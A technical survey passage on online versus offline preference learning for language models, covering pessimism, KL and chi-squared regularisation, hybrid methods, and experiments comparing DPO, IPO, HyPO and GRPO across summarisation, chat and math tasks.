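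Greedy sampling has its strongest guarantee when β is large, which is also when there is least to learn. At β = 1, the reference policy is at most 0.125 below the optimum. At β = 0.1, the theory does not settle how well greedy sampling performs for rewards in this range, because the greedy bound is enormous and the counterexample does not apply. The counterexample does apply at β = 0.02, but the actual delay could still be anywhere from 260 rounds to the upper bound.

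If rewards range from 0 to 5 instead, the exponential factor at β = 0.1 is as large as in the last column. The figures for optimistic sampling assume a modest eluder dimension and a bonus the learner can compute, but both assumptions may fail for a large neural network.

Kim and colleagues' result is consistent with the counterexample. On-policy DPO needs a first batch at least as large as C, because that whole batch comes from π_ref. In the two-response problem at β = 0.02, it takes about 780 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing the better response at least once. Xie and colleagues' result concerns the period before the better response first appears, and Kim and colleagues describe the rapid improvement that can follow.

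Kim and colleagues' theorem is not useful for the two-response problem, because the optimal policy there gives the worse response a probability of only 7 × 10⁻⁹. This makes λ at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the required batch becomes far too large to be practical. Their guarantee is informative when the optimal policy still produces a variety of responses.

Whether a bonus can help much therefore depends on how C compares with the number of comparisons a developer can collect. Suppose that number is a million and the target distance is 0.1. Ignoring constants, C·ln(R/ε) is at most a million for any reference policy as long as β is above about 0.16. For smaller β, whether a million comparisons are enough depends on the actual value of C, which may be far below its limit. If C is about 1,000, ordinary sampling finds the informative responses in its first batch, and a bonus could reduce the total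 only slightly. If C is a billion, on-policy sampling may never get past the waiting period. XPO's guarantee still holds then, if coverability is low. If coverability is also in the billions, none of these guarantees is useful with a million comparisons.

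## The case for offline learning when the data cover good responses

The online methods all need a person or another model to label new responses during training. Offline learning avoids that cost and delay. A developer collects the comparisons once, can inspect and filter them before training, and can run several methods on the same data. Its theoretical guarantees may require the data to cover only one good policy, so coverage of the rest of the policy class can be poor.

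Ordinary offline training often suffers from overoptimisation, in which the policy's true reward falls while its estimated reward keeps rising. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that much of this happens because the algorithms make poor use of the dataset, rather than because the dataset contains too little information to prevent it.

### Pessimism

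Suppose a dataset contains one option with an average reward of 0.5 over 100 trials, and 1,000 other options with one trial each. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. About 100 of them will have given 1 on their only trial, so a learner that picks the option with the highest observed average will choose one of these and get an average reward of 0.1.

A pessimistic learner subtracts from each option's average reward the margin that an optimistic learner would add. With a margin of 1/√n after n trials, the option tested 100 times scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the lucky options tested once score 1 − 1 = 0. The learner then picks the well-tested option and earns 0.5. Offline learners need this caution because they cannot run another trial, which is how an online learner would discover that its optimism was mistaken.

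Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply this idea to rewards that are linear in d known features. Like several optimistic methods, theirs keeps all feature weights close to the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, but it scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these weights give it:

score(π) = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · ‖φ_π − v‖

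Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, v is a fixed reference vector, and f is the width of the confidence set. The norm is large in directions where the compared responses rarely differed, so the second term penalises policies that depend on poorly measured features. The method subtracts v because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

With n comparisons, the shortfall of the resulting policy is at most of order Λ·√(d/n), apart from a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. Λ is the value of the norm for the optimal policy alone, so poor coverage of other policies does not weaken the bound. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for every offline method. They also construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 however large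 n is, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to general reward classes, including neural networks, with a three-step method called FREEHAND.

1. Fit a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function whose likelihood is close to that of the best fit.
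3. Return the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a fixed source of responses, where the worst case is over the reward functions kept in step 2.

Zhan and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of comparisons is enough to compete with any target policy that the data cover. But the third step searches over policies and, for each policy, over reward functions, which they acknowledge is computationally hard in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same objection to a method that subtracts the largest disagreement between two plausible reward functions. Pessimistic methods thus had the same practical problem as the early optimistic methods, whose confidence sets nobody could compute for a language model.

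### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Zhu and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty might already be a practical form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to the data. Huang and colleagues prove that it is too weak for that.

If π_ref gives a response with probability q, then n pairs sampled from π_ref contain it about 2nq times, and the error in its estimated reward is of order 1/√(nq). Making the response 100 times rarer under π_ref multiplies this error by 10, but for a policy that gives the response half the time, it raises the KL penalty by only ½·β·log 100, or about 2.3β.

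Huang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with four responses. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe response with reward ½. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The rest of the probability goes to a common response with reward 0. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses.

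About 14% of datasets with n = 1,000 pairs contain neither rare response. Both reward functions fit such a dataset equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong one. At β = 0.05, the DPO policy for the wrong function gives the bad rare response 96% of the time. Its average reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy.

In this example, the safe response drops from 50% to 4% and the common bad response almost disappears, so every response in the dataset loses probability. Several groups have observed a similar effect in language models, where DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected responses.

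The example's formulas give DPO a shortfall of only 0.03 against the safe response at β = 0.145, so the example does not show that DPO must fail. Huang and colleagues extend the failure to every value of β with a more elaborate construction.

### χ²-regularised preference optimization

Their remedy is a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which depends on the average density ratio under the new policy:

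C^π = E_π[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ]

C^π measures how well data from π_ref cover π, and it is never larger than the maximum density ratio. It also limits how much harm an inaccurate reward estimate can do. Let e be the error in the estimated reward difference between a response and one from π_ref, and let s² be its average square on the data. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|e| = E_ref[ (π/π_ref)·|e| ] ≤ s·√C^π

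If training subtracts β·C^π from the estimated reward, errors can raise a policy's score by at most s√C^π − βC^π, which never exceeds s²/(4β), however poorly the data cover the policy. A KL penalty does not guarantee this bound, because a policy can have a moderate KL divergence and a very large C^π.

The penalty would work in the two-stage recipe, with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. To get a loss like DPO's, Huang and colleagues need a formula for the reward in terms of the optimal policy. The χ² penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula breaks down, so they add the KL penalty as well. The optimal policy then satisfies

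r(x,y) = β·φ(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt, where φ(z) = z + log z

As in DPO, the constants cancel when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The loss of χ²-preference optimization (χPO) is

L(π) = −Σ log σ( clip[ βφ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − βφ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

The clipping keeps the difference between −2R_max and 2R_max. The only other change from DPO is the extra z in φ, since DPO uses log z alone. The extra term dominates when the ratio is large. With β = 0.1 and a reward range of 1, the optimal policy can give a response up to 22,000 times its reference probability under the KL penalty, but only up to about 11 times under the combined penalty.

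The next table applies the formulas for both methods to the four-response example, again with n = 1,000 and the wrong reward function.

| | β = 0.145 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO: probability of the bad rare response | 3% | 96% | almost 100% |
| DPO: shortfall against the safe response | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| χPO: probability of the bad rare response | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| χPO: shortfall against the safe response | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

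The guarantee compares the χPO policy π̂ with any policy π* one might wish to match. With probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, the shortfall in reward, without any penalty, is at most of order

V_max · exp(2R_max) · √( C^π* · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that Π contains the optimal policy for the combined penalty, and that the rewards implied by policies in Π differ by at most V_max. If we ignore the numerical constant and set R_max = 1, V_max = 2, C^π* = 2, 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, the bound on the shortfall reaches 0.1 at about 430,000 comparisons.

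χPO's bound has nearly the same form as XPO's, but it depends on coverage of one policy instead of coverability. XPO therefore has the better guarantee in Xie and colleagues' two-response problem, while χPO's is better when the class contains many very different policies but π_ref already produces the best response often.

The best β for χPO depends on C^π*, which the developer does not know. A β chosen without it still gives a guarantee against every policy at once, but the bound then contains C^π* instead of its square root. Too large a β makes the method very conservative. In the earlier example with one good response of reference probability 0.001, the optimal policy under the combined penalty gives that response only 0.9% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 96% under the KL penalty alone. Raising the 0.9% to 50% would require lowering β to about 0.002.

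### Reversing the sign of the bonus

VPO, the optimistic method that Cen and colleagues proposed for online learning, also has an offline form. It reverses the sign of the bonus, so that training minimises

L(π) − αβ · E_cal[ log π(y|x) ]

where L is the DPO loss and the average is over responses from the calibration policy π_cal. The added term now raises the probability of these responses. If π_cal is the reference policy, the method amounts to DPO combined with ordinary fine-tuning on reference responses.

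Cen and colleagues show that the resulting policy maximises a worst case:

the minimum, over reward functions r, of J(r,π) + L(r)/α

J(r,π) is the regularised reward of policy π if r is the true reward, and L(r) measures how badly r fits the labels. The criterion resembles FREEHAND's, but it penalises poor fit instead of setting a strict limit on it. For linear rewards, the shortfall provably shrinks like 1/√n if the data cover the optimal policy and the feature differences vary enough.

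The equivalence with a worst case requires a convex set of policies, and the set that a neural network can represent is generally not convex. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the method loses its single-policy guarantee and fails on the same kind of example as DPO. They find this surprising because XPO uses the same term with the opposite sign, and its guarantee does not require convexity.

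In simulated bandits, offline VPO had a consistently smaller shortfall than a plain maximum-likelihood fit. Cen and colleagues also trained two Llama 2 models and Flan-T5-XL on multiple-choice science questions, and report that VPO performed consistently well against DPO and a related method, IPO. The training pairs compared the correct answer to each question with every wrong option, so this experiment is a weak test of pessimism, which is mainly meant to handle responses missing from the data.

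### Coverage of all policies or only nearby ones

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need the comparison data to cover all policies, whereas training a reward model on the same data and then sampling from the changing policy requires coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref.

Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy produces only y₁ and y₂. Suppose a policy's implied rewards, β log(π/π_ref), are too low by 0.01 for both responses. The difference between them is still correct, so this policy has exactly the same DPO loss as the optimal one, and more data from π_ref would not help. But the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ add up to only exp(−0.01/β), and the rest goes to y₃. At β = 0.1, the policy produces y₃ 9.5% of the time. Because the reference policy never produces y₃, the KL divergence is infinite and the regularised reward is −∞.

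Real language models give every text a nonzero probability, so the penalty would be finite. If π_ref gives y₃ a probability of 10⁻²⁰, y₃ alone contributes about 0.4 to the penalty at β = 0.1. y₃ could also be nonsense, since the data don't constrain its quality.

The two-stage recipe avoids this failure because it measures the KL penalty on samples from the current policy. About one sample in ten would be y₃, and its penalty would push the policy back. Song and colleagues also assume that the reward model's output stays between −R′ and R′, which developers can enforce by clipping. The KL divergence of the final policy is then at most 2R′/β. If s² is the average squared reward error on the data, the shortfalls are at most of order

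- DPO: C_all · s
- two-stage recipe: C_near · s

C_all is the largest density ratio for any policy, and C_near is the largest for policies within the permitted KL divergence. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is 20, so C_near can still be very large. Song and colleagues conjecture that coverage of the optimal policy alone is not enough for the two-stage recipe because the KL penalty is too weak to provide pessimism, which is the same reason Huang and colleagues give.

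The two-stage recipe uses no new human labels, so the result supports sampling from the policy during training, but not collecting more comparisons.

Song and colleagues also conjecture that other offline contrastive methods share DPO's weakness. χPO appears to be an exception, but its theorem rules out the problematic policy in advance by limiting the implied rewards. A similar limit would constrain DPO much less. With V_max = 2 and β = 0.1, density ratios could reach about 20 under χPO and about 490 million under DPO.

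### HyPO: offline labels and unlabelled samples

Song and colleagues turned their analysis into a method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimises

L(π) + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Each training step draws a batch of labelled pairs from the fixed dataset to compute the DPO loss L. It then samples unlabelled responses from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence, and updates the policy using both terms. The method needs no reward model or further labels, but each step takes more compute than in DPO because it generates text.

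They tested it first on summarising Reddit posts, with Pythia models of two sizes, three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fall in KL divergence is large compared with the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where it is 4.3 points and each method has a standard deviation of about 2.5. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy when both methods trained for five passes over the data instead of one.

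In a second test, they trained only the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of chat responses, rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than PPO, which uses a reward model. Controlling the KL divergence therefore does not close the whole gap between DPO and the two-stage method. Song and colleagues suggest that the reward model may generalise better to new responses. This is one of several explanations relevant to Tang and colleagues' experiments.

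### Faster rates under a fixed KL penalty

The bounds described so far for pessimistic methods require a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² for an error of ε. If the goal is regularised reward at a fixed β, the number can be proportional to 1/ε, because the shortfall is proportional to the square of the reward error. Logarithmic regret online has the same explanation. Wu and colleagues credit Zhao and co-authors with a 2025 proof of the 1/ε rate for a pessimistic method whose data cover only the optimal policy.

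Wu and colleagues then show that pessimism is unnecessary for the rate. Their offline method fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and returns its optimal policy. For Bradley-Terry comparisons with rewards between 0 and 1, it is enough to have

n ≥ (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

where N is the number of reward functions in the class. C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from π_ref, and it is about 1 if the data come from π_ref. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 120,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 8 × 10¹³ at β = 0.1.

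The exponential factor replaces a coverage assumption, because the KL penalty keeps every candidate for the optimal policy within a factor of exp(1/β) of π_ref. Wu and colleagues describe their condition as single-policy coverage, but that policy is π_ref. The guarantee becomes useless when a small β lets the optimal policy move far from π_ref. The faster rate does not conflict with Kim and colleagues' offline lower bound, because that bound concerns the error in the policy's weights.

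Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, remove the exponential factor for the two-policy game under general preferences. Their method fits the payoffs by least squares and computes the Nash equilibrium of the estimated game. The total amount that the two players could gain by deviating is at most of order

(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni · log(|G|/δ) / n

where G is the class of payoff functions. At β = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 1,010. The corresponding factor in Wu and colleagues' theorem for general preferences is about 10³⁹.

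The proof uses the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. When we compare the estimated equilibrium with the true one, the errors on pairs in which both players deviate cancel. Errors remain only on pairs in which one player keeps to the true equilibrium policy, and the KL penalty limits how far these can move the solution. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that takes less computation, replacing the exact equilibrium with T rounds of self-play against the estimated payoffs. This adds an error of order 1/(β√T) and needs no new labels.

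Offline learning under general preferences requires a stronger coverage condition. C_uni is small only if the data cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent. If the data-collecting policy gives some response a probability of one in a billion, and the payoffs of that response can vary independently of the others, C_uni is on the order of a billion. Some such condition is necessary because we cannot know that a policy is unbeatable without knowing how its rivals do against it. Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single policy is not enough under general preferences. The case for offline learning is therefore strongest when a hidden reward exists, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

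### Responses absent from the data

In the four-response example, χPO protects the learner from the bad rare response but does not find the good one. No offline method can find it reliably. When neither rare response is in the dataset, swapping their rewards leaves the data unchanged, so a method must return the same policy in both cases. Averaged over the two cases, that policy's reward is at most ½, whereas the best response has reward 1. An online learner that compared the two rare responses directly could pick the better one with 95% confidence by taking the majority of 11 labels.

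Offline learning can find a good response that is absent from the data if its reward is related to the rewards of responses in the data. Song and colleagues prove that, with linear features, DPO can raise the probability of the best response when it is missing from the dataset, while lowering the probability of every response in the dataset. For example, suppose three responses are equally likely under π_ref and have a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3. The data contain only the first two, and according to the labels, the second has a reward higher by 1. If the reward is linear in the feature, the third response's reward must be higher by another 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the three responses 2%, 12% and 87% of the time.

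This success depends on the linearity assumption. If the third response is actually the worst of the three, the labels on the first two don't change, so DPO with the linear class still chooses the third 87% of the time.

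## Whether missing exploration explains the practical gap between online and offline training

Online preference learning usually produces better language models than offline preference learning. The online methods in the main comparisons have no exploration bonus, so their advantage has to come from on-policy sampling, the way the new responses are labelled, or passive exploration, through which a learner eventually tries responses that a fixed dataset leaves out.

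### The gap at equal distance from the starting model

Tang and colleagues ran the most detailed early test, in 2024. They used the same loss online and offline, namely IPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the sigmoid with a squared error:

( log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

With the default β = 0.1, the target is 5, so training pushes the model to multiply the winner's odds against the loser by e⁵, or about 148. The four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers.

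The experiment used the original human labels only to train an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, which then relabelled all the pairs. Its labels were treated as the truth. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model trained on the same pairs and then evaluated the policy's new responses. These responses therefore added no information about human preferences, or even about the golden model's preferences.

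Tang and colleagues also used the golden model to evaluate the trained policies, measuring their win rate against a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts. They plotted this win rate against the KL divergence from the starting model, to compare policies that had moved equally far from it. With both methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policies overoptimised. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. They did better even though the online runs used a single setting, while the offline results came from a search over learning rates, values of β and training lengths.

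### Five explanations and their tests

The explanation closest to exploration is coverage, meaning that the online run may include a wider range of responses. To test it, Tang and colleagues saved every pair generated during an online run and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly, because each batch still comes from the policy being trained at that point. They then shuffled the pairs, so the policy still trained on every response from the online run, but no longer at the point when it would have generated them.

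On most of the datasets, training on the shuffled data was hardly better than ordinary offline training. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did. The shuffled dataset contained the responses that the offline data lacked, so if missing responses were the only problem, training on it should have closed the gap. Its failure to do so on most datasets is the strongest evidence in the study against missing exploration as the main cause.

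Poor data quality did not explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues replaced both responses in every pair with responses from the finished online policy and had the golden model label them, but the offline win rate stayed low. IPO's theory predicts that the trained policy should beat the policy that generated the data, but it assumes that the data-generating policy covers all responses. The new data compared very good responses only with each other, so it did not show that they were better than what the starting model writes.

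The evidence is mixed on whether classification accuracy explains the gap. The proxy preference model classified 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70% when used as classifiers. However, among the offline runs, a policy's accuracy was largely unrelated to its win rate. The online policies wrote better responses but classified the fixed pairs correctly less than half the time. Making the policy a better classifier is therefore unlikely to help, although a more accurate labeller might.

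To test whether the contrastive loss caused the gap, Tang and colleagues instead fine-tuned on the winner of each pair. The gap remained on two of the three datasets they tested. With this loss, however, the shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so having the right responses was enough to close the gap.

Using larger models had a similar effect. As the policy grew from 770 million to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank only slowly, but on two of three datasets, training on the shuffled online data came much closer to the online result. Responses missing from the offline data may therefore matter more for large models than the main experiment suggests. However, even the largest of these policies is small by current standards, and all the evaluations used prompts from the training set.

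### Coverage or the ease of judging

Another explanation, from Song and colleagues' coverage theory, is that offline DPO cannot control what the policy does on responses outside the data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this explains only part of the gap.

They find the gap puzzling because a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none. They also prove that DPO and the two-stage recipe give the same policy if the reward models and the policies can represent the same reward functions, the optimisation is exact and the policy class contains the solution. Each policy is optimal for some reward function, so searching for the policy that best fits the labels is equivalent to searching for the reward function that best fits them.

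In practice, online training gave better policies than offline training when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human comparisons. For the online version, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and the worst. With the same number of training steps, the online policy had a higher win rate as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of preference data. A second pass of offline DPO did not close the gap, but a round of online DPO improved the finished offline policy without any new human labels.

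They argue against the coverage explanation because both versions used the same regulariser and because, as the HyPO results showed, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close the whole gap. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because online sampling puts the policy's own responses into the DPO loss, where the same formula can control them much better.

Their own explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model only has to score finished text, while a policy has to choose every token based on how good the possible continuations are. They compare this to a maze, where a learner can recognise a successful path after seeing a few that reach the goal without crossing a wall, but has to learn the right direction in every cell to navigate. On this view, the comparisons are enough to learn a simple reward function, and online training then searches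 only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches the much larger set of all policies.

Several measurements fit this account. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out labels better than one built from a policy's token probabilities, and the DPO form did worse still. The models that predicted labels better were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did this almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

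If this explanation is right, the gap should also disappear when writing a response is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways, each time training an offline DPO policy with a round of online DPO.

- With summaries of only two words, the online round raised the win rate by about 1 point at most.
- They also replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A judge then has to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. The online round brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

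Both results match the prediction, but neither isolates the cause. Limiting summaries to two words also leaves far fewer responses to cover. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model has no access to the reference for a new prompt, so its labels may have been too poor to help any method.

### Giving offline training a better labeller

If the advantage of online training comes from the reward model, offline training should also benefit from using one. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with a golden reward model based on Mistral 7B, then used the relabelled data to train Pythia policies with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes. A separate preference model, trained from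 the same checkpoint on the same pairs, estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the DPO policy did and was better at judging newly generated responses.

Their method, DP3O, keeps the original response pairs but mixes the recorded labels with probabilities from a separate preference model. If judges prefer one response 70% of the time, a single recorded label has a 30% chance of favouring the other, while a good preference model gives a probability close to 0.7 every time. Zhang and colleagues report that DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. Exploration can't easily explain this result, because DP3O generates no new responses. However, if the preference model is a different language model from the policy, it may also contribute knowledge from its own pre-training.

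A better labeller did not close the gap between online and offline training in every experiment. The labels in Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset came from the separate preference model, but offline IPO still fell behind online training on most datasets.

### The same labeller for fixed and fresh responses

A cleaner test of on-policy sampling gives both methods the same labeller and changes only whether the responses come from the current policy. Kim and colleagues did this for Reddit summaries with a small Pythia policy and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. On-policy DPO generated new pairs in each of five rounds. The off-policy version trained five times on the first round's pairs, so both started with the same data. Across five repetitions of the experiment, judged by GPT-5 mini, the on-policy version kept improving and ended well ahead, while the off-policy version levelled off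 early and got worse after its first pass.

They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat, using UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Besides DPO, they tested reward distillation, which trains the policy directly on a reward model's outputs. REBEL fits the policy's log-probability ratios to differences in reward, using the previous round's policy as the reference. A calibrated version subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already learned. Preference distillation fits the win probabilities implied by the reward model and keeps the original reference policy. None of these methods has an exploration bonus.

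The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent. The starting model scored 32.0.

| Method | Off-policy | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with calibration | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 44.1 |

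The off-policy results use three passes over the data for the first two methods and five for REBEL. Off-policy DPO achieved about 69% of the improvement that on-policy DPO made in three rounds, and it was ahead of on-policy DPO after the first round. New responses gave an advantage only once the policy had changed, as the coverage-improvement theorem would suggest.

Preference distillation is directly relevant to the labeller explanation because its on-policy and off-policy versions both learned from the reward model's probabilities, yet the on-policy version finished 7.5 points ahead. In off-policy training, these probabilities gave a lower win rate than DPO's ordinary labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Reward scaling may be partly responsible, since Kim and colleagues multiplied reward differences by 100 before converting them to probabilities.

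REBEL's score fell slightly after the third round, while the calibrated version was still improving in the fifth. Kim and colleagues had predicted a decline because resetting the reference policy weakens the KL penalty with every round. The fall only weakly supports that prediction, because it is less than one point and the chat table does not show how much scores vary between runs. On general tests such as MMLU, on-policy and off-policy DPO gave nearly the same scores.

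### How fresh the responses have to be

Semi-online methods fall between fully offline and fully online training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered this range by varying how often the model that generates responses receives the latest weights. That model remains the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, throughout the offline version and is updated at every training step in the fully online version.

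They trained on math problems, where software checks the answers, and on user requests from the WildChat dataset, where the Athene reward model scores the responses. They also tested GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. All scores in the table are percentages. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval responses, and GPT-4o judged those for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

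| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
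| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, responses up to 100 steps old worked as well as fresh ones, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling did no harm. Responses can lag behind the policy, but they still need to be updated as it changes. In the chat task, a 100-step lag made training unstable. That task used only 1,000 prompts, so 32 steps already covered all of them once.

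In the mathematics comparison, the online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference policy, while the offline run kept the original one. Some of the 5-point gain on Math500 may therefore come from a weaker KL penalty. The team updated the reference policy because online runs with a fixed one were more likely to collapse into very short answers. In the chat experiments, all the DPO runs used a fixed reference policy and β = 0.01, and the gap was still large.

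The size of the chat gap is less certain because it depends on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval instead of 83.1. Responses also grew longer during training because the reward model gives longer responses higher scores, although the benchmark partly corrects for length. The gain did not extend to math, where online training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

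Online sampling also did little about rare successes in the mathematics runs. DPO needs one correct and one incorrect response, so Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any problem on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. In a later run that mixed mathematics and chat, this removed about half the mathematics problems from each batch. A problem that the model never solves gives no training signal, however many new responses the model produces. The policy's randomness also fell sharply during online and semi-online training on mathematics, and adding a term that rewards randomness did not reliably prevent this.

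*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a related effect of model size on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a version of GRPO solved 32.5% of the problems, slightly fewer than the best offline methods, and cost 46 times as much. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it solved 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning, and improved more than any other method. Passive exploration therefore works when success is already reasonably common. The paper's explanation for the larger gain is that the larger model produces enough correct solutions for its training data to improve along with the policy.

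### Offline data that narrow the gap

Offline training works better when the responses in the dataset resemble the starting model's own. Tang and colleagues compared several offline datasets whose responses came from different stages of an online run. Pairing responses from the starting model with responses from the online policy after 800 steps gave much better results than pairing responses from the policies at 800 and 4,000 steps. The original dataset was also hard to improve on, because the starting model had been fine-tuned on responses from it. A large difference in quality between the two responses in each pair did not by itself ensure good results.

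In one of Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the starting model generated all the offline pairs and GPT-4o labelled them. A round of online DPO from the same starting model did no better than offline DPO. This is unsurprising, because the online round only drew more responses from the same model and labelled them with a reward model instead of GPT-4o. But sampling from the finished DPO policy and training again improved the results further. Offline training on good initial data can therefore match the first online round, but later rounds can still improve on it.

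*CroCo* (2026) changed the source of the training pairs and kept the rest of the training procedure fixed. DPO on pairs of EuroLLM-9B's own responses improved that model's results in 10 of 14 settings. With pairs from a different model, aya-3B, the gains over the starting model were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the data rather than its quality, but changing the model that writes the responses can change both.

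One possible reason is that DPO can fit a preference label without changing what the model writes. Suppose both responses in a pair are very unlikely under the current policy. With β = 0.1, making the loser e⁵⁰ times less likely shrinks the pair's gradient to about 1% of its initial size but barely changes the model's output. For a 500-token response, this is a drop in log-probability of only 0.1 per token. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) cites earlier work in which preference learning stalled in roughly this way. It hypothesizes that fine-tuning on suitable responses first would help, because the preferred ones would already be likely when DPO begins.

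The quality of the preferred responses matters too. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that improving the preferred responses consistently helped DPO, while changing the rejected ones made little difference. Their analysis gives a reason. If the winners follow a distribution π_w and the losers follow π_l, independently of each other, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

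π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

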